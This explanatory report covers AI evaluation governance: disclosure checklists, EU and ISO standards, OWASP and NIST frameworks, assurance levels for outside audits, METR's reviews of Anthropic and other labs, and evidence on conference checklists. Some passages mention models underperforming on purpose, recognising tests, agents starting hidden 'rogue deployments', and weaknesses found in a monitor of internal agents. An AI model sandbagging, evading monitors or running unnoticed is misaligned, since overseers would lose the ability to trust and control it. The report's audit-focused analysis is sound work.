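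EvalCards addresses what happens after a reader finds a fault, which the other three mostly leave open. Dhar and colleagues want each report to link to a form for challenging its claims, name the team responsible and give a deadline for replies. Confirmed faults should lead to a correction or further testing. Without a process like this, a published score can stay the same even after a reader finds an error.

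### A complete report of an invalid test

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply with STREAM even if the evaluation is highly flawed. For example, suppose a developer asks its model 100 questions about dangerous laboratory work with the model's safeguards on. The model refuses 40 and answers 50 of the other 60 correctly. The developer counts refusals as wrong answers and reports a score of 50%, with an interval from 40% to 60%. It had registered in advance that a score below 65% would rule out expert knowledge, so it concludes that the model lacks this knowledge.

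The report could disclose the question format, who wrote the answer key, which safeguards were active, the 40 refusals, and that nobody had time to try to get around them. It could earn full marks for disclosure, but its conclusion still wouldn't follow, because the score partly measures the model's willingness to answer, as with the refusals on Cybench. Someone who broke the safeguards would care only about what the model knows.

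A careful reader could work out from the report that the model got 83% of the questions it answered right, and that its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 50% to 90%. Readers who don't do that arithmetic will remain falsely reassured. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, but a developer that ignores this advice loses no marks as long as its report states which version it tested.

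## Formal standards and what they require

STREAM gives points for describing a test, even if the test is bad. A formal standard can also require people to run the test in a certain way. It carries more weight than a checklist, because buyers can write it into contracts and governments can give it legal force. But standards take years to write, and some of those most relevant to testing AI are still drafts.

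### How committees make a standard

After someone proposes a standard, a committee of experts, who usually join through their national standards bodies, drafts and revises it until no important group still has a serious objection. Standards bodies call this consensus, though it doesn't require everyone to agree. The national bodies comment and vote, and the committee revises the text from time to time after publication. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards at least every five years.

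The European standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, show how long this can take. The Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and standards supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests these standards, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee. The Commission then reviews each published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise.

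The dates below come from the Commission, the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up the joint committee |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the missed deadline to August 2025, which the committee also misses |
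| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect |

The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, and the first standard took 41 months from request to legal effect. In less time than that, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, found it faulty and stopped using it. A standard that required it as the coding test could have been out of date on publication.

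The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

To speed things up, the two bodies asked the joint committee to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), each draft still goes to a public enquiry, but if the result is positive, the bodies also skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A mistake reported during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first published version.

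NIST is trying to shorten the time it takes to write standards. It writes a "zero draft" with public input and submits it to an American committee, which can propose it to the international committee on AI. One of these drafts is about testing AI. After NIST submits a draft, the usual consensus process applies, and NIST expects no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

Who sits on a committee matters because its members decide what counts as an adequate test. CEN and CENELEC describe participation in theirs as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. But one organisation questioned the Commission about the bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee, and later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent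 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### From a broad duty to a testable requirement

An outsider can check a requirement only if it includes an obligation, a method of checking, evidence and a pass criterion. "The system shall be robust" includes only an obligation, and a vague one, because a system might handle spelling mistakes well but fail under a deliberate attack. NIST notes that characteristics such as robustness each need their own set of measurements, and that the right measurements depend on context.

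Suppose the tax office wants its assistant to cope with the different ways people phrase a question. It could write:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Rewording questions without changing their meaning shall lower the share of correct answers by less than five percentage points |
| Method | Someone outside the development team rewords 500 held-out questions, and a second person confirms that the correct answers haven't changed. The assistant answers both versions once, with the same settings |
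| Evidence | Both versions of each question, the transcripts, the marks and the model version |
| Pass criterion | The upper end of the 95% interval for the fall is below five points |

Suppose the assistant gets only the original version right for 6% of the questions and only the reworded version right for 3%. Its accuracy has fallen by three points, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √((0.09 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.026

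The interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the assistant fails. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the upper end would be about 4.9 points, and the assistant would pass.

Under a simpler rule requiring only that the measured fall be below five points, an assistant with a true fall of exactly five points would pass about half the time, compared with about one time in forty under the stricter rule. If the test is small, the tax office therefore risks accepting a bad assistant under the simpler rule. The stricter rule shifts the risk to the developer, whose assistant may fail even if it is good.

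The new requirement is much narrower than "robust". It doesn't cover attacks. An assistant that is equally bad at both versions would also pass, so the office needs a separate requirement for accuracy.

### Certifying an organisation and testing a system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how managers review the results. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets it.

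A certificate doesn't establish how accurate a model is, whether its test had a correct answer key or whether anyone tested the version now on sale. BSI (2026), the British standards body, notes that the standard's requirements for verification and validation apply to processes, and that organisations can select which controls to adopt. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls in place.

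HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, requires a company to consider at least every six months whether its training data needs further protection against certain attacks. The company must also document its reasoning, reconsider after a security incident and carry out any measures it decides are necessary. An auditor can check all of this from dated documents, but the check establishes little about the model, because a company that wrongly decides each time that it needs no further measures could still pass.

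The Commission asked for a new European standard partly because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the AI Act. For example, BSI's comparison shows that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The new standard, EN 18286, fills such gaps, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns the organisation. The European standard on accuracy and robustness is more relevant to evaluation, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that EN 18286 "changes everything" is too strong there. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists the accuracy and robustness standard as a draft, dated January 2027. The cybersecurity standard went to enquiry in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows.

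The number of finished documents is a misleading measure of progress. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the joint committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 34-page overview of testing AI systems, for the people who run the tests (ISO, 2025). It applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI, and testers using it choose their methods according to the risks. For the tax assistant, one risk is that it will keep quoting last year's rates, so a tester might select questions whose answers have just changed. A tester who overlooks that risk could follow the document without ever asking such a question.

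The document is a technical specification, a format ISO uses when a subject is still developing. ISO lists the next part of the series, on verification and validation analysis, as a draft.

Ideally, a buyer would have evidence about both the organisation and the system. A certified company is more likely to notice when someone skips a planned test, but someone still has to examine the test itself.

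### OWASP's security requirements

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. Its AI Security Verification Standard 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects from training data to monitoring. A volunteer community produces it rather than a recognised standards body, so it isn't strictly a formal standard.

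Each requirement belongs to one of three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic controls for every AI system.
- Level 2 covers systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions.
- Level 3 covers systems that need protection from sophisticated attackers, such as those in critical infrastructure.

The tax assistant would probably need level 2 because it handles personal data. A higher level here mainly means more demanding controls, whereas under the Common Criteria it means a more rigorous examination. A buyer therefore also needs to ask who checked the controls and how.

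OWASP aims to include only requirements that someone can check by testing, inspection or audit. For example, one requirement is to verify that "agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". An agent uses these credentials to prove its identity to other systems, and replacing them regularly limits the damage if someone steals them. An assessor can compare the schedule with the record of replacements. But the requirement doesn't set a maximum interval, so a company that replaces credentials every ten years would meet its literal wording.

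A companion wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement, which should help different assessors reach the same verdict. An assistant could meet all 191 requirements and still give bad tax advice, because they cover security and safety rather than knowledge of tax law.

### NIST's custom assessments and blind tests

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released on 7 August, takes a looser approach. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, in which "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The tax office might use them as follows.

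| Stage | What the tax office might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it wants fewer taxpayers to act on wrong advice |
| Define and construct | Choose measures, such as errors by type of question, and build tests from real enquiries |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests, then try the assistant with a small group of taxpayers |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide what the results justify and what remains untested |

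The first three stages resemble the planning procedure from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The fourth covers interpreting the results, which the Network's guidance leaves out. NIST closed comments on the draft on 6 October and doesn't appear to have published a later version.

The draft warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people make it a target. For this reason, Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard set of tests. But an organisation that chose an easy objective could complete all four stages without learning much.

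NIST's voluntary Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) gives developers much less control over the questions. Data providers submit a task and an unpublished dataset, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The tax office could in principle submit its own enquiries and find out how leading models handle them.

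NIST's AITE program is eventually meant to have hundreds of tests, but it launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to accept very few additions in the first of four phases. The first three tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*.

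As with SecureBio's private tasks, secrecy makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find, and the data provider and NIST are responsible for finding them. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly because they are easy to add, so the first results may not represent the most important subjects.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The European standards in development are for high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice. Unlike following a cited standard, following the code doesn't create a presumption that a developer complies with the law.

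According to the Network's guidance, the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are sensible aims, but two assessors can't be expected to reach the same verdict unless each aim has a method and a pass criterion.

To test internal validity, or whether the measurement is sound, an assessor could give the grader answers known to be wrong and require it to reject all of them. To test external validity, or whether the result holds beyond the test, the assessor could compare a model's benchmark score with its score on a random sample of real requests. To test reproducibility, a second team could rerun the evaluation from the same files and check that the two scores differ by no more than a margin set beforehand.

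Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check, but a bad test can still be reproducible, because a wrong answer key produces the same wrong marks every time. Internal and external validity can conflict. For example, cutting off internet access prevents cheating but makes a test less realistic.

### Whether certification reduces errors

According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), EN 18286 will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Nobody can yet know whether it will, because it took legal effect less than two months ago. A January 2026 NIST report on how to measure the impact of AI standards lists agreement on basic concepts and terms among their purposes. A standard could achieve that without making any test score more accurate.

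Research on the Capability Maturity Model offers the closest evidence, and it modestly supports the idea that disciplined processes reduce software defects. Those studies examined maturity levels in conventional software, so they don't show how an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate affects an AI evaluation.

Comparing certified and uncertified companies wouldn't answer the question either. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, and certification may change how many of their incidents they record. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and records 5 of them. After certification, it has 12 and records 10. Its incidents have fallen by 40%, but the number it records has doubled.

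A fairer study would take companies that all want certification and choose at random which go first. A year later, auditors could search for errors without knowing which companies had gone first, as they would to test a maturity scale. Detecting an effect on rare, serious incidents would take a much larger study.

### Flexible guidance or fixed requirements

The main argument for flexible guidance is that AI changes faster than committees can agree. NIST gives this reason for leaving specific methods out of its zero draft on testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, likewise argues that voluntary standards leave room for rapid technical change. Its members would bear much of the cost of stricter rules, but EN 18286 took 41 months to produce, which supports the Chamber's point about speed.

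Over a career in technology risk assessment, Marks has found that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. A fixed list of tests can encourage this, especially when managers only want to know whether the system passed.

When flexible guidance lets each company choose its own objective, tests and pass mark, buyers can't easily compare two products, and auditors have little basis for rejecting a weak evaluation. Such guidance can also become a paperwork exercise. Marks himself expects pressure to standardise NIST's framework.

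A fixed requirement doesn't have to name a benchmark, though. A requirement to run an agent that does nothing through the grader and report its score would have been as useful in 2021 as it is now, and so would a requirement to separate the tuning items from the held-out set. Such requirements go out of date slowly because they concern the test rather than the model. A committee could make them compulsory and leave the choice of tasks to guidance, which it can update more often.

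Numerical thresholds are harder to fix. If the tax office always used the same kinds of rewording, a developer could train its assistant on them until they lowered its accuracy by less than five points. The assistant might then understand real taxpayers better, or it might only have learned the testers' habits. To find out which, the office would have to keep changing the rewordings, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

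## Outside audits and levels of assurance

A developer can complete a checklist, or declare that it meets a standard, without showing anyone the evidence. In an outside audit, an independent party also examines the evidence. This makes the developer's answers more credible, because an incorrect "yes" is more likely to be caught.

Suppose 80% of developers keep the questions they use to tune a model separate from the ones they use to score it. When a checklist asks whether they did this, all of them answer "yes", and so do three-quarters of the developers who mixed the two, mostly in good faith. After a "yes", the chance that the questions were separate is only 84% (0.80/0.95), up from 80%, and it stays at 84% if an auditor reads only the completed form. If the auditor compares the two lists of questions and misses one overlap in ten, a confirmed "yes" raises the chance to 98% (0.80/0.815).

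### Access, time, competence and money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what auditors of the leading AI companies need. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, they also need access to a version without them.

Auditors also need to know what else the company runs. They might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but never learn that staff use a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people take a finding about one part to be about the whole.

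The developer worries about leaks, and the auditor has to stop the developer from training on the test questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems outside normal use.

An auditor with only a few weeks has to take much of what the company says on trust. Few organisations have experts in everything from biology to computer security, so a lead auditor may need to hire specialists and take responsibility for their work.

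Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. In other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. So few companies build the most capable models that a specialist auditor with four clients paying equal fees would get 25% from each. Many AI experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

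### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means a more thorough examination, as with the Common Criteria levels for security products. It doesn't mean a safer product, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | Feasible when (forecast of January 2026) |
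|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months of private tests, some red-teaming and interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Months of work: rerunning some company tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, comparing policy with practice | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
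| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, staff and decisions | Years of continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

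| Level | Example of a conclusion | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of API testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results | Problems in records outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
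| AAL-3 | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Most concealment; changes that make earlier findings out of date | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

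The cost estimates are rough guesses, and the forecasts for the top two levels assume large investments. AAL-4 draws on arms control and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all of the most capable AI systems and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if developers took this advice.

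### One claim at three levels

Suppose a company claims its model "cannot reliably" break into well-maintained software using a flaw nobody has reported. The auditor first has to define "reliably", for example as succeeding in more than 10% of attempts.

At AAL-1, the auditor makes 60 attempts through the API and none succeeds. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to about 6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval says nothing about better prompts or tools that the auditor didn't try. The auditor could write:

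> In three weeks of testing through the API, the version we received failed all 60 attempts. We found no evidence that it can reliably do this with the prompts and tools we used.

At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks the model's internals for signs that it is holding back, and confirms that customers get the same model. If the attempts still fail, the wording can cover the model on sale:

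> The deployed model cannot reliably do this by any method that we or the company tried. We assume that the records we sampled are typical and that the company did not deceive us.

At AAL-3, the auditor can see every model and keeps watching:

> None of the company's models, released or unreleased, can reliably do this by any method known to us. We will withdraw this conclusion if a new model or a major change makes it out of date.

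More access can also overturn the claim. If better elicitation at AAL-2 led to four successes in another 60 attempts, the interval would run from about 3% to 16%. That range includes the 10% threshold, so the auditor could no longer support the claim that the model "cannot reliably" do the task. The AAL-1 statement would still be true as written, because it reported only what the auditor had found by then. But a company that shortened it to "auditors confirmed our model can't do this" would be claiming something that only the later work could have justified.

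### What METR saw and found

METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has published several reviews of developers' risk assessments. It takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and they give it free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models.

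In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was less sure that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an auditor working before release wouldn't have had.

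The May review is the clearest case of an outsider finding an error. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey would have been weak evidence even without this error. If all 16 people had answered "no", the 95% interval would still have included the possibility that up to about a fifth of similar staff disagreed.

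METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR found the error about three months late, and correcting it changed the report's reasoning more than its conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their most capable internal models and received private information about how staff used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work. The companies could redact confidential details but had no power to approve the report. They could also withdraw quietly, so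 readers can't tell whether another company took part and then left.

A review in October had stricter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed.

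#### The November assessments

METR published two more reviews on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is useful because the threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

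The second assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) opened its summary with "twice as quickly as last year", without the range.

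Readers can't properly check the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, so refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent.

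Bot Mutiny also describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

### The forecasts compared with 2026

The forecast for AAL-1 was unlikely to be wrong, because Brundage and colleagues already counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first such audits. Three contributors to their paper work at METR. METR's review used redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

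The forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 looks slightly optimistic. The autumn assessment at Anthropic comes closest to that level, with its interviews, internal data and months on site. But it examined one question instead of the company's safety practices as a whole, and Anthropic cancelled the check on computing power. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, which probably cost well below the million dollars that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

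No published review appears to come close to AAL-3, which would take years of continuous access. A company that wanted an AAL-3 audit next month would probably struggle to find an auditor able to do it. The forecast of early 2027 could still be right, because it was about when such an audit could begin to work and depended on investment.

### A standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with outside testing, does have a standard for how evaluators operate, called AEF-1. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR (2025). Brundage and colleagues describe some of its requirements:

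- An evaluator's payment must not depend on the results.
- Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, including how to elicit an ability and what counts as success.

The last requirement addresses a common weakness. If the developer chooses the test, it can use one its model is sure to pass, and the evaluator then only confirms the expected result.

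The payment rule leaves a gap, since an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work.

### The White House Accord and other rules

On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

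The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who agrees on access and scope in December may find in January that the contract doesn't allow the necessary checks. Contracts could avoid this by letting the auditor widen the scope once the standards appear. As with ISO certification, good internal controls wouldn't show that any particular evaluation was sound.

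The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as recent state laws that help make assessment central to the oversight of advanced AI. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the California and New York laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor checking only compliance with those laws would have no reason to look for such harms.

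Federal proposals differ over who should evaluate AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the leading companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes a wider range of proposals, including private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, and a government office that approves systems before release. An office that can block a release could act on a faulty evaluation before the model causes harm, whereas a private certifier can only refuse its certificate.

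### Objections and remedies

In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology points to research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit can do harm if a company shows the certificate to people who assume the audit covered more than it did.

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to companies choosing their own assessors. Suppose a model should fail, but each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If the company tries three auditors and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Every auditor in this example is honest, so stricter ethics rules wouldn't help.

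The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and help fund the auditors through fees from companies that opt in. Assigning one auditor to each company would bring the chance of a wrongful pass back to 20%, as long as the company couldn't reject the auditor and ask for another. It would also weaken auditors' incentive to please their clients. However, a company expecting a bad result might not opt in unless buyers or the law demanded an audit.

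The Federation prefers this to having an agency do the audits, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might face the same political pressure, though it would leave the judgements to several private auditors.

Accreditation would give buyers some evidence that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect the audits themselves and withdraw credentials for bad work, as a US board does for the auditors of public companies. This matters because a qualified auditor can still work carelessly. They also cite financial auditing research that found results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, a rule that AI auditors could adopt now with little effort.

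In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to. Accrediting auditors won't help if nobody knows how to measure what they are auditing. Cotra argues that companies should make the evidence public so that researchers can develop better methods, which is hard to reconcile with audits that rely on confidential evidence.

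Her objection is strongest for predictions about loss of control and much weaker for ordinary errors in an evaluation, for which good checks already exist. An auditor can rerun a sample of tests, run the grader on an agent that does nothing, look for questions used in both tuning and scoring, and recount the answers to a survey. An accrediting body could start by giving candidate auditors an evaluation with known faults and counting how many they find.

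## Evidence from machine-learning research

Since 2019, several machine-learning conferences have made authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Researchers have analysed thousands of these checklists, but mostly by counting the answers and asking reviewers whether the checklists were useful. Very few have checked the answers against the work itself, or compared work done with a checklist to work done without one.

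### Shared code at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced three measures together in 2019. Authors had to complete a reproducibility checklist, the organisers asked for code with accepted papers, and volunteers tried to reproduce some of the results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

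The checklist may have had little to do with this. The organisers also had a policy that expected authors to share code but didn't require it. ICML, another leading conference, encouraged code sharing in 2019 too, and 67% of its accepted papers came with code. It didn't adapt the checklist until 2020. The 2018 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because NeurIPS authors whose papers were accepted tried an early version of the checklist that year.

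The organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a paper, and 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, but they may have thought better of the checklist because they liked the paper. The question didn't cover any benefit to authors, who might have used the checklist to fix something before a reviewer saw it.

The programme included one rough check on honesty. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the answers for the other 28.5% were probably false, but reviewers may also have overlooked a link. Many reviewers did not look closely. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 reviews but had opened it in only 2,255 of them (43%).

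Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. They list the accuracy of authors' answers among the questions still to be studied.

### Papers that answered yes to everything

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists of 10,405 papers submitted to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to state whether their paper included items such as the number of parameters in each model or a link to the code. The conferences were more likely to accept papers with more "yes" answers.

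The exception was papers with "yes" for every item. There were 664 of these, about 6% of the total, and their acceptance rates were between 3 and 10 percentage points below the average for their conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked "yes" throughout to get past a compulsory form. That is plausible, because few authors could truthfully answer "yes" to every item. One item covers how authors collected new data, but only 44.5% of papers had any, so the correct answer for the rest was "not applicable".

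There is another possible reason for the low acceptance rate. Papers with new data had an acceptance rate about 3 points below average, and answering "yes" to every question includes claiming to have new data. This could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. The researchers couldn't check this by reading the 664 papers, because the conferences had supplied the answers without titles or authors.

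The checklist included an attention test, an item on describing the model that nearly every author should be able to answer with "yes", and 96.3% did. This detects people who tick "no" for every item, but not those who tick "yes" for every item. An item for which the true answer is almost always "no" would detect them.

The general trend doesn't show that completing a checklist improves anything, because careful authors probably both report more and write better papers. Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. In 2014, NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, who reached different decisions on 25.9% of them.

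Magnusson and colleagues also compared the newer papers with 50 from 2018, before the checklist, and found that eight of ten items appeared more often. But the 2018 figures came from hand checks by other researchers, while the newer figures were authors' own claims. Suppose a hand check found an item in 50% of the old papers, and 65% of authors now say they include it. If only 71.5% of those claims are true, as with code at NeurIPS, the real figure is 46%, slightly lower than before. The same correction would lower the share of papers with a link to code from 45.9% to about 33%.

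### Comparing the answers with papers and code

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, one of the conferences they had studied, published them in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 EMNLP papers.

In 6% of the checklists, the authors contradicted themselves, for instance by denying that the study had human participants and then confirming that the paper reports how much they were paid. Some authors cited their "Limitations" section to show that they had discussed the risks of their work, when the section covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao don't report how common this was. A reviewer who saw "yes" and a section number would have had to read that section to discover the problem.

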